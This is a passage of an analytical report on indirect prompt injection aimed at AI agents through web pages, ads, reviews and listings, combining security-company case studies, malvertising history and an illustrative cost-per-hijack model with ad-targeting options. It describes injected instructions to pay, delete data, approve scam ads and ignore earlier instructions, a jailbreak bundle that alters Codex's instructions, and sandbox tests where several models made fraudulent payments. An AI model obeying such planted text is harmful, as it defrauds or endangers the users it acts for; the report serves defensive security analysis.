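The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting an AI moderator to approve content (9.5%). The table lists ten of Unit 42's examples.

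| What the text asked an AI system to do | Unit 42's severity rating | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word millions of times | Low | Nobody |
| Call a job candidate extremely qualified | Medium | The candidate |
| Write only praise for a spa | Medium | The spa |
| Recommend a fake betting site | High | The site's operator |
| Buy a pair of running shoes | High | The seller |
| Sign the user up for a paid plan | High | The service |
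| Make a donation | High | The recipient |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | High | The account's owner |
| Reveal a company's contact data | Critical | Whoever receives the data |
| Delete a database | Critical | Nobody, as far as one can tell |

Unit 42 rates injections by the harm they aim to cause, not by how likely an AI system is to obey them, because defenders seldom see which ones succeed. A one-line instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even though a visiting agent could do damage only if it had access to a database. Another page with destructive commands also told AI systems to stop scraping it, so its author may have wanted to keep them away. Some of the 14.2% is probably protest or mischief.

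The requests for money are stronger evidence of criminal intent, because several came with working payment links. But Unit 42 does not report that any agent paid.

Many of the texts were also cruder than those in the experiments. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the methods as social engineering, which often meant claiming special authority or presenting the request as a test. Several examples ordered the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Such an order got no clicks in the AdInject trials. People who publish injections therefore seem to be behind the researchers in this respect, although crude injections are also the easiest for a security company to find.

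Much of this text would never reach a phone agent that works from screenshots. Visible text made up only 37.8% of the delivery methods, and most of the rest hid the text from human visitors.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google scanned several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is fast growth for three months, but without a starting number, the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

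Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections on live sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists their aims, which include financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys (the passwords that programs use). Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and takes this as a sign that some authors share tools.

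### A scam page written for an AI ad reviewer

One case in the survey involves advertising. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, so its author was probably serious. As far as Unit 42 knows, this was the first report of a malicious injection against an AI ad reviewer.

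Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which injected text like this has fooled an ad reviewer in actual use. It also doesn't name an ad network that checked the page or show that an AI reviewer ever read it.

The scam targeted people. The injection was meant only to get the page past review, the second of the six steps from placement to gain, and the rest would have been ordinary fraud. A scammer can therefore profit from this kind of injection even if no phone agent ever sees the ad, which gives criminals a reason to practice injection now. Someone who wanted to reach phone agents through an ad might have to deceive both the AI reviewer and the agent, with different text for each.

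The survey's figure of 9.5% for injections against AI moderators suggests that there were other such pages, but Unit 42 describes none of them in detail.

### A $3 license key and a fake crypto site

Unit 42 collected injections without testing them on agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns and reports how 26 models responded to them. Zscaler sells cloud security services, including one that detects these pages.

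The first campaign used a site that imitated the documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that agents and people looking for the library would find it. In hidden text, the operator told agents that a programming error came from a missing license and that a $3 developer key would fix it. This made the payment look like a routine part of the user's task, as closing the ad did in AdInject. A buyer who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key.

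The site's visible page offered people the same worthless key. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than $3, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. There is no evidence that an agent outside the test ever paid the $3.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account whose ten repositories linked to similar websites. Some of their names refer to restaurant bookings, sneaker releases and visa applications, so the operator may have been targeting ordinary errands as well as programming tasks. One of the websites is the running-shoe page from Unit 42's survey. Zscaler and Unit 42 therefore both found some of the same operator's work, and adding their cases together would overstate the number of attackers.

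For its test, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. It ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no real money, and set no spending limit. Its instructions told the agent to work independently and choose its own tools. With 4 of the 26 models, the agent made the fraudulent payment:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Gemini 3 Flash
- Llama 3.3 70B Instruct
- Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct

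This shows that the text on a live site could make some agents pay. The 22 other models are harder to judge because a model that resisted once might not resist every time, and Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tested each one. Zscaler also describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test in which the agent could spend freely. On a phone, Gemini's pause before payment should prevent a model deceived by the same text from completing the purchase by itself.

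The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake site was the official one and that they should rank it first in answers about DeBank. Zscaler removed the payment tools from its agent and asked each model which sites it trusted, with three different sets of information:

| What the model received | Models that trusted the fake site |
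|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler counts 2 of the 26 models as deceived, although each failed in only one condition. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but having a genuine page for comparison apparently helped. A phone agent that reaches a landing page through an ad has no genuine page to compare it with unless it looks for one. Even with the fake site alone, 25 of the 26 models were not deceived.

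### Prompt adware

Check Point, also a security company, introduced the term "prompt adware" in November 2026 for altered instructions that make an agent show ads. The term does not refer to ads that attack agents. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes the company's example, a free bundle called Haiou for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

People install the Haiou bundle to get around Codex's safety restrictions. It also changes Codex's standing instructions so that its reply to a greeting includes an ad for a paid gateway, a service that passes requests on to AI models. The change persists across sessions. In Check Point's tests, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code recognized a similar attempt and refused to comply.

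The evidence for this behavior is good because Check Point examined the files and the bundle is public. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) reports that users starred the bundle 403 times and copied the repository 77 times in the four months after its release on GitHub. These figures indicate some interest but don't show how many people installed it. A separate tool for configuring Codex also includes the bundle, so some users may have received it that way.

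Drimel warns that the same method could quietly bias an agent's recommendations or leak confidential data. Check Point observed neither. It did not see Haiou steal anything and found no sign that the gateway is malicious.

Haiou also reaches the agent very differently from a planted review or ad. The user installs the bundle, which then changes instructions that the agent is supposed to trust. A stranger's review or ad appears on the screen, and the agent has to be tricked into following it each time. Resistance to planted on-screen text might therefore offer little protection against a bundle like Haiou, and the success of such a bundle is little evidence that ads would work.

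The commercial motive is more relevant because marketplace sellers and advertisers share it. Check Point thinks the author gives the bundle away to win customers for the gateway. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught slipping instructions to AI assistants also wanted customers. Some of the clearest real cases of manipulation thus come from people promoting a product.

### Injection tools for sale

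Criminals have begun advertising prompt injection tools to each other. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described discussions and offers on closed criminal forums. Tarre's *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (2026) reports that subscriptions started at around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with injections in them. One sample PDF contained instructions for an agent to stop its task and send spreadsheets to the attacker.

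Proofpoint, which sells email security, observed the offers, the discussions and some samples. Because the forums are closed, outsiders can't check its account as easily as they can check a public website or a GitHub bundle. An offer doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it, and sellers on a criminal forum have an incentive to exaggerate. Proofpoint says that attackers are still experimenting and that it is uncertain how reliably agents would obey. Underhill (2026) noted in November, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that the company had not established that criminals were using these techniques widely.

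Proofpoint's warning about advertising is particularly relevant to phone agents. It found evidence that attackers plan to put injections into malvertising (ads bought or hijacked to deliver malware, scams or phishing), and it expects to see this in the coming months. The evidence shows intent rather than an actual attack. The plans Tarre describes also rely mainly on text hidden in a web page's code, which would reach agents that read the code but largely miss those that use screenshots.

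The monthly price is low for anyone who already runs scams, but such tools may not save an attacker much work. AdInject's most successful text was a short false notice, which takes little skill to write. Getting it past ad review and in front of a suitable agent is likely to be harder, and Tarre mentions no tool that does this.

### Why the known cases don't involve phones

None of the live attacks that Unit 42, Zscaler and Check Point describe reached an agent through a purchased ad slot, an app-store review, a marketplace listing or a social post, and none involved a phone agent. The November 2026 reports on prompt adware and criminal tools added no cases of either kind. Attackers may still have tried. There are three plausible reasons for the gap, and their importance varies by attack.

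Phone agents are still new and work in a limited number of apps. Most views of an ad would therefore come from people, and an attacker who posts a review or listing might wait a long time for an agent to come across it.

People are also easier victims than agents. Proofpoint reports that criminals still use established methods against people because they work. The operator of the fake license site tried to collect money from both people and agents with the same page, which takes almost no extra work. An ad has much less room for added text, and a scammer whose ad already deceives people would gain little by rewriting it for a small number of agents, particularly when those agents stop before payment.

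These two reasons are probably enough to explain why nobody has reported a theft through a phone agent. If such thefts were common, some victims would notice the missing money and complain, even without knowing how it happened.

Poor detection could hide subtler attacks. Common Crawl archives the code of web pages, so it misses most ads that load later and most content that appears only inside apps. An ad on a phone may be gone half a minute after the agent reads it, and usually only the user and the agent's provider could have a record of the screen. The detectors in AgentHazard and MIRAGE missed much of the injected text even when researchers had planted it themselves.

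A seller might mislead a shopping agent without leaving a visible victim, as with the diverted sales in StakeBench. The lack of reports therefore offers some reassurance about theft, but very little about biased listings and reviews.

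## The Google Ads screen-locker campaign, an example of ordinary malvertising

Nobody has reported a prompt injection reaching an agent through a purchased ad slot, but criminals regularly use such slots for malvertising against people. In September 2026, the security company Netskope described a campaign in which Google Ads led people to pages that made their computers look locked. An attacker targeting agents could reuse much of the campaign's setup, but not its main method of concealment.

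### From the ad to the phone call

Marquez (2026), in *A Fake Security Locker, Delivered by Google Ads*, traces the scam from the ad to the fake warning. Together with press reports, his account gives this sequence:

1. Someone visits a legitimate website and clicks an ad. TechSpot's *Fake "locked computer" alerts in Google Ads are tricking users* (2026) mentions maps, weather, real estate, sports and document-hosting sites.
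2. The landing page shows a loading message and then an ordinary-looking online shop named ShopEase.
3. Once the visitor moves the mouse, the page fetches a fake security warning from the scammers' server, in a version for Windows or for Mac. If this fails, the visitor sees only the shop.
4. The visitor's next click puts the page into full-screen mode, which hides the address bar and tabs. Windows users see an imitation of a Microsoft Defender scan, and Mac users see false Apple alerts. The page also hides the cursor, plays sounds, slows the browser and interferes with the keys that would normally close it.
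5. The warning displays a phone number. Callers reach a scammer who wants a payment, personal information or remote access to the computer.

The computer is never locked, and the scam doesn't need to install anything. The scammers make their money through the phone call. In similar scams, people posing as Microsoft or Apple staff persuade callers to buy gift cards or log in to their bank accounts to pay for "repairs", according to Malwarebytes' *Dozens of Google products targeted by scammers via malicious search ads*.

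Between August 31 and September 14, Netskope saw users at 619 customer organizations click on these ads. About 62% of the organizations were in the United States, 16% in Japan and 14% in Australia. Netskope found the ads on at least 284 websites and linked them to more than 250 Google Ads campaign IDs. Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026) adds that the scam pages were on 457 hosts and that nobody had broken into the websites that showed the ads.

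The 619 are organizations, each of which may have had one click or many. Netskope sees only its own customers' traffic, so the campaign probably reached far more people. A smaller wave had come through ads in Bing's search results in February. Netskope's *Malicious Bing Ads Lead to Widespread Azure Tech Support Scams* (2026) reported that users at 48 organizations, all in the United States, had clicked on them.

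### Where most people drop out

Netskope's figures cover clicks on the ads but not the people who saw an ad and ignored it. Because Netskope's software blocked the scam pages, the figures also can't show how many of the people who clicked would have called or paid.

A different campaign gives a rough idea of how many ad impressions produce a victim. Guardio Labs' *DeceptionAds* describes ads that led to a fake captcha, which spread the password-stealing program Lumma. The campaign had over a million ad impressions and thousands of victims a day. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, less than 1% of impressions produced a victim. The share of people who became victims could be higher, since one person may see the same ad several times.

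Most people who saw the screen-locker campaign's ads probably ignored them, because ignoring an ad takes no effort. Some of those who clicked must have closed the browser or asked someone for help instead of calling, and some callers must have refused to pay. This would explain the elaborate lock screen, since the scammers needed to keep the few people who had clicked.

### What a malvertiser needs

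A campaign like this needs an advertiser account, a creative that passes review, a landing page, a way to hide that page's real purpose from reviewers, and a way to collect money. The creative can look harmless. Google has restricted ads for third-party tech support since 2018, but the scammers' ads appeared to lead to a shop. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds* (2026) reports that more blatant ads, with fake virus warnings, also got through.

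Landing pages are easy to replace, and the scammers' use of 457 hosts suggests that they expected to lose some. In the earlier tech-support scam that Malwarebytes describes, the address changed at regular intervals, which made blocking individual addresses almost useless.

Cloaking hides a page's purpose by showing reviewers one page and the intended victims another. The screen-locker campaign used mouse movement to tell them apart, so an automated scanner that opened the page without moving a mouse would have found only a harmless page. Confiant's *SourTrade* describes an operation that has run ads since late 2024, imitating the trading site TradingView and two cryptocurrency brands. The operation shows its targets in 12 countries a convincing copy of a site they trust, and shows security researchers a blank page.

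Scammers can get such filters as a service. Kelley describes 1Campaign, a cloaking service for malicious Google ads that the security company Varonis uncovered. Its developer has maintained it for more than three years and supports customers through Telegram channels. The service scores visitors as they arrive and shows the scam only to some of them. In one campaign, it let through only 10 of 1,676 visitors. Many of the rest may have been scanners or people outside the target group, so the share of potential victims turned away may be well below 99%. Still, such strict filtering suggests that the scammers would rather lose a large part of their audience than let a reviewer see the page.

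The website that displays the ad has little control over any of this. Novaknown cites the account of one publisher who found AdSense ads on his site that led to similar fake warnings. He stopped them by removing AdSense altogether.

### Stolen advertiser accounts

A malvertiser can open an advertiser account or steal one. A stolen account lets the thief use a real business's identity and spend its money. Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* describes how thieves used hijacked accounts to buy fake ads for Google Ads. The ads led other advertisers to a false login page, so money from one stolen account could pay for ads used to steal others. One such ad ran under the name of a business registered in Paraguay and appeared in the United States and several other countries.

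Thieves can also turn a victim's advertising budget into cash. According to AdExchanger's *People Managing Google Ad Campaigns Are Getting Their Accounts Seized By Scammers*, they run ads that generate fraudulent clicks and collect part of what the victim pays for those clicks.

Criminals were still putting considerable effort into such thefts in late 2026. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) reports on a phishing operation uncovered by the security company Island. The phishing websites imitated advertising tools for well-known AI products and invited visitors to connect their ad accounts. The site imitating a tool for Meta's AI agent Muse appeared a little over a week after Meta launched the agent.

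The button for connecting an account opened a fake browser window, drawn entirely by the scam page, with an address bar that showed a genuine Google address. An operator then followed each victim's login live and chose which security check to show next, such as a request for a code from a text message. This let the operator get past protections that would stop someone who had only a stolen password.

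The operation uses a person's time for every login, which is good evidence that advertiser accounts are valuable. However, the report gives no price for a stolen account, and ad accounts weren't the only target, since the operation also sought logins for the workplace service Okta.

Even people who know online advertising well can fall for such pages. Rijo (2026), in *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console*, recounts how David Vallejo, who builds debugging tools for Google's advertising and analytics tags, searched for "cloud console" and clicked an ad. It led to a false login page that relayed everything he typed to Google and sent Google's responses back to him. Vallejo noticed almost immediately, changed his password and reported no loss. The same method would work against someone who manages ads through a Google account, though this page wasn't aimed specifically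 at advertisers. A passkey would have protected him, because the browser offers it only at the genuine address.

An attacker could use a stolen account in the same way to place an injection in an ad. That would complete the first of the six steps from placement to gain. The company that owns the account would pay for the ad, and an investigation would lead to that company first.

### Measurements since 2012

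Researchers have measured malvertising for more than a decade, sometimes by counting the websites that show malicious ads and sometimes by counting the ads themselves. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) examined 90,000 popular websites over three months and found that hundreds of them, at most about 1%, had shown malicious ads. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) collected over 600,000 ads and judged about 1% of them malicious.

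Rastogi, Shao and colleagues (2016) extended this work to phones in *Are these Ads Safe*. They ran more than 600,000 Android apps in the United States and China and followed about 1.5 million links and ads out of them. Their findings included a fake antivirus scam, false offers of free iPads, and ads for harmful programs disguised as movie players. The apps themselves could be harmless, because the danger came from the pages that the ads opened.

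Recent figures come mainly from companies that sell ad-security products and are based on impressions. GeoEdge, whose report Novaknown cites, found that 0.32% of impressions from Google's ad supply, or about one in 300, were malicious in the second quarter of 2025. The rates on two other platforms were 0.61% and 1.09%. Tech-support scams made up 18% of the malicious activity.

Confiant's *MAQ Index H1 2025* (2025) covers 550 billion impressions from January to June 2025, on tens of thousands of sites and apps. In Confiant's *MAQ Index* (2026), no country in the data had a security violation rate above 0.50% in 2024, but three did in 2025. The rate doubled in Spain and Great Britain and tripled in France. Confiant attributes the differences between countries to uneven enforcement, since the same groups ran the same campaigns in each.

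The 2014 study counted each ad once, however often it ran, while the newer figures depend on how often each ad appeared. Confiant also monitors mostly premium publishers, which may have fewer bad ads than the rest of the web. The lower recent figures therefore don't show that malvertising has fallen by half since 2014. Malicious ads appear in all of the measurements, but only as a small minority, around 1% or less.

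Malvertising methods have changed more clearly than malvertising rates. Many older malicious ads exploited flaws in browsers or their plug-ins to install malware without the user's help. Since late 2024, a leading way to spread password-stealing programs has been to trick victims into installing them. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* explains that a false captcha or error message tells people to copy a command and run it on their computers. This bypasses defenses that look for malicious downloads. The screen-locker campaign's pages can succeed without any malware.

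Phone users face versions of the same scams. Sophos' *Faking it* found that the ad networks behind fake computer alerts also carried many pages imitating phone system warnings. Some led to tech-support scams and others to unwanted apps, including overpriced ones in Google's and Apple's app stores.

### How an injection in an ad would differ

The table compares the screen-locker campaign with an ad like the one in the AdInject trials, which falsely told the agent that it had to close the ad to continue.

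| | Screen-locker campaign | AdInject-type ad |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the malicious part | On the landing page, behind the click | In the ad's visible text |
| Weakness exploited | A person's fear of losing the computer | An agent's readiness to clear obstacles |
| Software flaw needed | No | No |
| Immediate result of the click | A fake lock screen with a phone number | A visit to the attacker's page |
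| What the victim notices | A loud, full-screen warning | Possibly nothing |

An attacker's chances of getting through review depend most on where the malicious part is. Cloaking can hide a landing page from reviewers, but an AdInject-type ad has to show its false notice in the creative, which reviewers see just as everyone else does, because the notice is what makes the agent click.

That doesn't guarantee that a reviewer would reject it. atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026) describes an ad in the YouTube app that imitated an iPhone's full-storage warning. The blogger tapped it by mistake because his phone really was running out of space. He reported the ad twice, and Google declined to remove it both times. This is one person's experience, but the ad appeared in a phone app and used a false system notice, so it is close to what an attacker would need against an agent.

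An attacker could also keep the ad harmless and put the injection on the landing page, where cloaking would protect it. Unless a semi-drive-by ad opened the page automatically, the agent would need another reason to open it, such as a relevant offer like the one in the hotel-booking experiment.

Existing cloaking tools may not suit this purpose, since scammers designed them to keep automated visitors out. A browser agent might look like a scanner and see only the harmless page. A phone agent is harder to tell from a person because it uses a real phone with the owner's apps and accounts. That would help an attacker get the agent past the filter, but it would also make it hard to keep ordinary users from seeing the injection, and some might report it.

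Both attacks exploit normal behavior rather than a software flaw that a company could simply patch. The lock screen uses browser functions such as full-screen mode, and the false notice relies on the agent closing whatever is in its way. People respond to scams differently, and a scam that fools one person in a thousand can still be profitable. Copies of the same model behave much more alike, so a text that works on one phone may work on most phones running that model until the developer retrains it. Retraining then protects all of the model's users at once, which a public warning cannot do.

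Malvertisers would also have to change their message to target agents. Fear works on people, but in the AdInject trials a false virus warning did far worse than a claim that the ad was blocking the task.

In the screen-locker campaign, a person who clicks ends up talking to a practiced scammer, who can answer doubts and apply pressure. An attacker targeting an agent has only the page that the click opens, and has to prepare everything on it in advance. Without a call center to staff, such an attack could run on many phones at once, but the agent may abandon the attacker's path partway, as often happened in the *ANGLER* tests.

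The lock screen works only if the victim notices it. Someone frightened into calling a number will remember the warning and may later realize it was a scam. A user whose agent pressed a fake close button in the background won't remember a warning and would see only an unexpected result, if anything.

This also makes a hostile ad hard to report. In *What is a cloaked ad?*, Google asks publishers for a screenshot and the ad's click string, a long web address that identifies where the ad came from. A publisher who can't supply the click string can send another identifier, but only for ads in web browsers, not in mobile apps. Without a record of the screen, a user who became suspicious an hour later would have nothing to send.

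## What a placement costs and whom it can be aimed at

Showing an ad on a phone usually costs the advertiser a cent or less, and publishing a review may take only time. But most views of ads and reviews come from people rather than agents, so the cost of one hijack, in which an agent reads and obeys the planted text, depends much more on how often agents see the placement than on the price of the ad.

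### Prices of in-app ads

Ad companies often publish prices as eCPM, the amount an app's developer earns from a thousand impressions. The advertiser pays more, because the ad network keeps a share. Graham's *2026 eCPM Insights you Missed Out On!* gives monthly averages for 2024 from more than 500 app publishers. The table shows the lowest and highest monthly averages for each of six countries.

| Country | Interstitial ad | Splash ad |
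|---|---|---|
| Japan | $9.23–$10.78 | $2.88–$3.72 |
| United States | $6.50–$8.57 | $6.50–$10.51 |
| Thailand | $2.52–$3.78 | $1.49–$2.00 |
| Brazil | $2.09–$3.67 | $0.54–$1.10 |
| India | $0.87–$1.12 | $0.44–$0.58 |
| Vietnam | $0.72–$1.51 | $1.22–$2.34 |

At these prices, an interstitial ad in India costs about a tenth as much as one in Japan.

Banners are cheaper, but estimates differ widely. Playwire, which manages ads for publishers, puts banner earnings at $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand impressions in rich countries and $0.20 to $0.80 worldwide. Adnimation's *Mobile Optimization in 2025* gives $0.15 for Latin America. Liftoff's *In-app advertising in 2026* cites an average of about $2.80 for 2024, more than three times the top of Playwire's worldwide range. These companies sell advertising services and take their data from different apps, so their numbers are rough guides.

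According to more recent figures from Singular, which measures app advertising, advertisers paid an average of $1.24 per app install in the first quarter of 2026 and got 2.27 installs per thousand impressions. Multiplying the two gives a cost per thousand impressions (CPM) of about $2.81 across all formats. The same calculation gives about $0.94 for Android game ads in South Korea and India. Ads for Android utility apps in the United States had the highest CPM, $23.02.

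An attacker can start with a small budget. *ADINT*, a 2017 University of Washington study of mobile ads, found that an individual with a website and $1,000 or less could use a variety of advertising services. At $5 per thousand impressions, $1,000 buys 200,000 impressions.

### The cost of one hijack

Three shares determine how many hijacks an ad produces:

- *a* is the share of impressions that appear while an agent is operating the phone.
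- *v* is the chance that the agent reads the ad.
- *s* is the chance that an agent that reads the ad obeys it.

A thousand impressions therefore produce 1,000 × *a* × *v* × *s* hijacks on average, and the cost of each is:

**cost per hijack = (CPM ÷ 1,000) ÷ (*a* × *v* × *s*)**

Suppose the CPM is $5 and agents see 0.1% of impressions, read half of the ads they see, and obey a quarter of those they read. One hijack then costs $40. If agents see 5% of impressions, it costs $0.80. The next table keeps the same illustrative values for *v* and *s* but uses several published prices.

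| Ad | CPM or eCPM | Cost per hijack, *a* = 0.1% | Cost per hijack, *a* = 1% | Cost per hijack, *a* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial in India, December 2024 | $1.12 | $8.96 | $0.90 | $0.18 |
| App ads worldwide, early 2026 | $2.81 | $22.48 | $2.25 | $0.45 |
| Interstitial in the US, December 2024 | $7.56 | $60.48 | $6.05 | $1.21 |
| Android utility app ads in the US, early 2026 | $23.02 | $184.16 | $18.42 | $3.68 |

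A cheap ad format may not save the attacker money, because agents may read it less often. Some of the agents that Nitu and colleagues tested ignored plain image banners altogether. A $1 banner that agents read 10% of the time costs as much per hijack as a $5 full-screen ad that they read half the time.

The model an agent runs on matters even more. Click rates in attack experiments combine *v* and *s*, because an agent has to notice an ad before it can click it. If every agent behaved like GPT-4o in the AdInject trials, the $40 hijack would cost about $5 per click. If every agent behaved like the best models of late 2026, against which no ad attack in *ANGLER* succeeded, the attacker might spend the whole budget without hijacking any agent.

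The formula gives an average, and a real campaign could produce many more or far fewer hijacks. In the $40 example, 100 of the 100,000 impressions reach agents, and the agents read the ad 50 times. The expected result is 12.5 hijacks. But copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so the attacker might get close to 50 if most of the agents run on a vulnerable model, or none if they run on a resistant one.

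### What a ban adds to the cost

An attacker also risks losing the advertiser account. Suppose the account is worth $200, another illustrative figure, and the network closes it after 100,000 impressions. The ads cost $500, so the total is $700 for 12.5 hijacks, or $56 each.

An earlier ban makes each hijack much more expensive. Each hijack costs $200 if the network closes the account after 10,000 impressions, and $1,640 if it closes the account after 1,000. With only 1,000 impressions, the attacker also has just a one-in-eight chance of achieving any hijack at all. Fast detection therefore deters this attacker more than a higher ad price does.

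The more people see the ad, the more likely the attack is to be detected, since any of them could report it. People see the ad about 8,000 times per hijack when agents account for 0.1% of impressions, but only about 150 times when agents account for 5%. A larger share of agents in the audience therefore makes an attack both cheaper and harder to detect.

A ban might also be hard to get around, because a few networks have much of the market. According to Garbar (2026), AppLovin and Google's AdMob together accounted for 51% of ad revenue from Android games in one company's data for the third quarter of 2026. An attacker whom both had identified and banned would have to use a stolen or false identity, or settle for smaller networks.

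### How many impressions agents see

No company appears to have published the share of in-app ad impressions that agents see. The nearest data come from websites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarizes a report by the security company HUMAN Security on more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025. In December, agents that carry out tasks in a browser produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Most of the rest came from programs that collect web pages in bulk.

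Agents' share of all traffic must have been below 1.7%, because people and ordinary bots also produce traffic. That share would have been 0.1% if AI systems had produced about 6% of all traffic. The lower illustrative value is therefore plausible for websites, at least for late 2025.

MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* reports a much higher figure from HUMAN Security's chief executive, who said agents produced about 2% of the traffic the company observed. The two figures can't describe the same traffic in the same period, because 1.7% of only part of the traffic can't equal 2% of all of it. The report's figure is safer to use because its definition is clearer.

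Agent traffic also grew nearly 80-fold in the year to December 2025. Similar growth would be more than enough to turn 0.1% into 5%, but such rates seldom last once the starting number is no longer tiny. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that July's agent traffic was about 11% above May's. HUMAN Security also reports a further 27% rise in August.

These numbers are for web browsing, not phone apps. In July, the AI browser Comet produced 47.1% of the agent traffic, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome 24% and OpenAI's Atlas browser 15.5%. HUMAN Security names no phone agent among the sources. News and other media sites received 43.5% of the traffic and shops 42%, so much of the traffic from browser agents goes to the kinds of sites where they would encounter ads and listings.

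On phones, the share probably varies greatly between apps, because agents such as Gemini work only in permitted apps. An attacker could therefore learn little about a grocery or ride-hailing app from an average across all phone apps.

### The same calculation for a free post

A post has no CPM, so the attacker divides its total cost by the number of hijacks:

**cost per hijack = cost of the post ÷ (views × *a* × *v* × *s*)**

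Suppose the account and the time spent on the post are worth $20. With the same values for *v* and *s*, the results are:

| Views of the post | Cost per hijack, *a* = 0.1% | Cost per hijack, *a* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $160 | $3.20 |
| 10,000 | $16 | $0.32 |
| 100,000 | $1.60 | $0.03 |

At $20, the post is cheaper per view than an ad with a $5 CPM once it has more than 4,000 views. A review that the app shows below hundreds of others may never get that many, so it may cost more per view than the ad even though publishing it is free. Any listing fee or payment to a reviewer would add to the $20. If the attacker pays the platform to boost the post, the price depends on the number of impressions, as it does for an ad.

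For a seller who only has to edit an existing product description, the main cost is the risk of losing the account. If the account is worth $1,000 and the seller earns $5 from each diverted sale, it takes 200 diverted sales to cover the loss.

If agents always read the description and obey it a quarter of the time, those 200 sales require 800 agent visits. That takes 800,000 total visits if agents make up 0.1% of visitors, but only 16,000 if they make up 5%. These inputs are illustrative. As more customers use agents, the attack becomes attractive to sellers with much less traffic.

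### What an advertiser can target

Advertisers can target ads by characteristics of the person, the phone and the situation. The table shows how some common targeting options could help someone reach agents.

| Targeting option | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|
| App | Avoids apps that agents can't operate and gives a clue to the task |
| Search keyword | Reveals what the person or agent is looking for |
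| Device model | Avoids phones that can't run a particular agent |
| Place | Selects countries where an agent is available, or sometimes a single building |
| Past behavior | Finds people whose interests or purchases suggest that they use an agent |

An attacker could reduce the cost considerably by showing the ad only on phone models that can run an agent. Suppose 5% of impressions appear on those models, and the agent is working during 2% of those. Across all phones, agents see 0.1% of impressions, and a hijack costs $40 in the earlier example. If the ad appears only on the capable models, agents see 2% of impressions, and the cost falls to $2. Other advertisers may bid more for new, expensive phones, but even at three times the CPM a hijack would cost only $6.

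Targeting by app or keyword can also raise *s*, because it lets the attacker fit the text to the task. For example, an ad shown after a search for a document scanner can refer to scanning.

None of these options distinguishes an agent's session from its owner's. A Pixel owner who sometimes uses Gemini has the same phone and apps whether the owner or the agent is operating it. Past behavior might identify that owner as an AI tools enthusiast, but the ad would still appear mostly when the owner, rather than the agent, was using the phone.

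### Can an advertiser single out agents?

No major ad network appears to sell phone agents as an audience, but ad companies are beginning to measure AI agent activity. DoubleVerify (2025), which checks where ads appear and who sees them, announced a product that measures how AI agents interact with ads, including browsing by agents such as Atlas and Comet. DoubleVerify analyzes nearly 2 billion interactions with AI agents a month, a total that also includes programs that only collect data.

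Such a tool identifies agents after they have seen an ad, so it doesn't let an advertiser show an ad only to them. But an advertiser who learned which sites attract the most agents could spend more there. The announced product is for browsers, and it is unclear whether anyone could identify an agent tapping in an ordinary phone app.

Legitimate advertisers may want that distinction too. According to MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*, advertisers may begin to include agents that represent real customers instead of excluding all automated traffic. If a network sold an audience consisting only of agents, the hijack in the example would cost four cents at the same CPM. The network would then have good reason to examine text aimed at agents more carefully than ordinary ads.

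Automatic bidding might also direct more ads to agents without anyone intending it. Ad systems bid more for people who seem likely to respond. In a contribution to Singular's report, the ad company VYBS describes setting a value for each user on every impression. If agents clicked an ad far more often than people, a similar system might learn to show it more on phones that agents often operate. No published study has tested for this effect, and removing agents' clicks from the data would make it less likely.

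### Following one person with bought ads

The most precise targeting aims an ad at a single phone. In the University of Washington study, Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno used this kind of targeting to follow people's movements. They relied on the mobile advertising ID, a code that identifies a phone to advertisers, and worked in three steps:

1. They obtained the phone's ID from its network traffic.
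2. They bought a set of ads for that ID, each limited to a different location, so that the locations formed a grid.
3. They watched the ad network's reports to see which ad it had shown, which revealed where the phone was.

The method located a phone to within about 8 meters if the person stayed in one place for about five minutes and used an app with ads. The person didn't have to click anything. The network also reported which app had shown each ad, so the researchers could learn which apps with ads a person used and when. They bought ads from only one network, but most of the networks they surveyed allowed targeting by advertising ID, and all of them reported which app had shown an ad.

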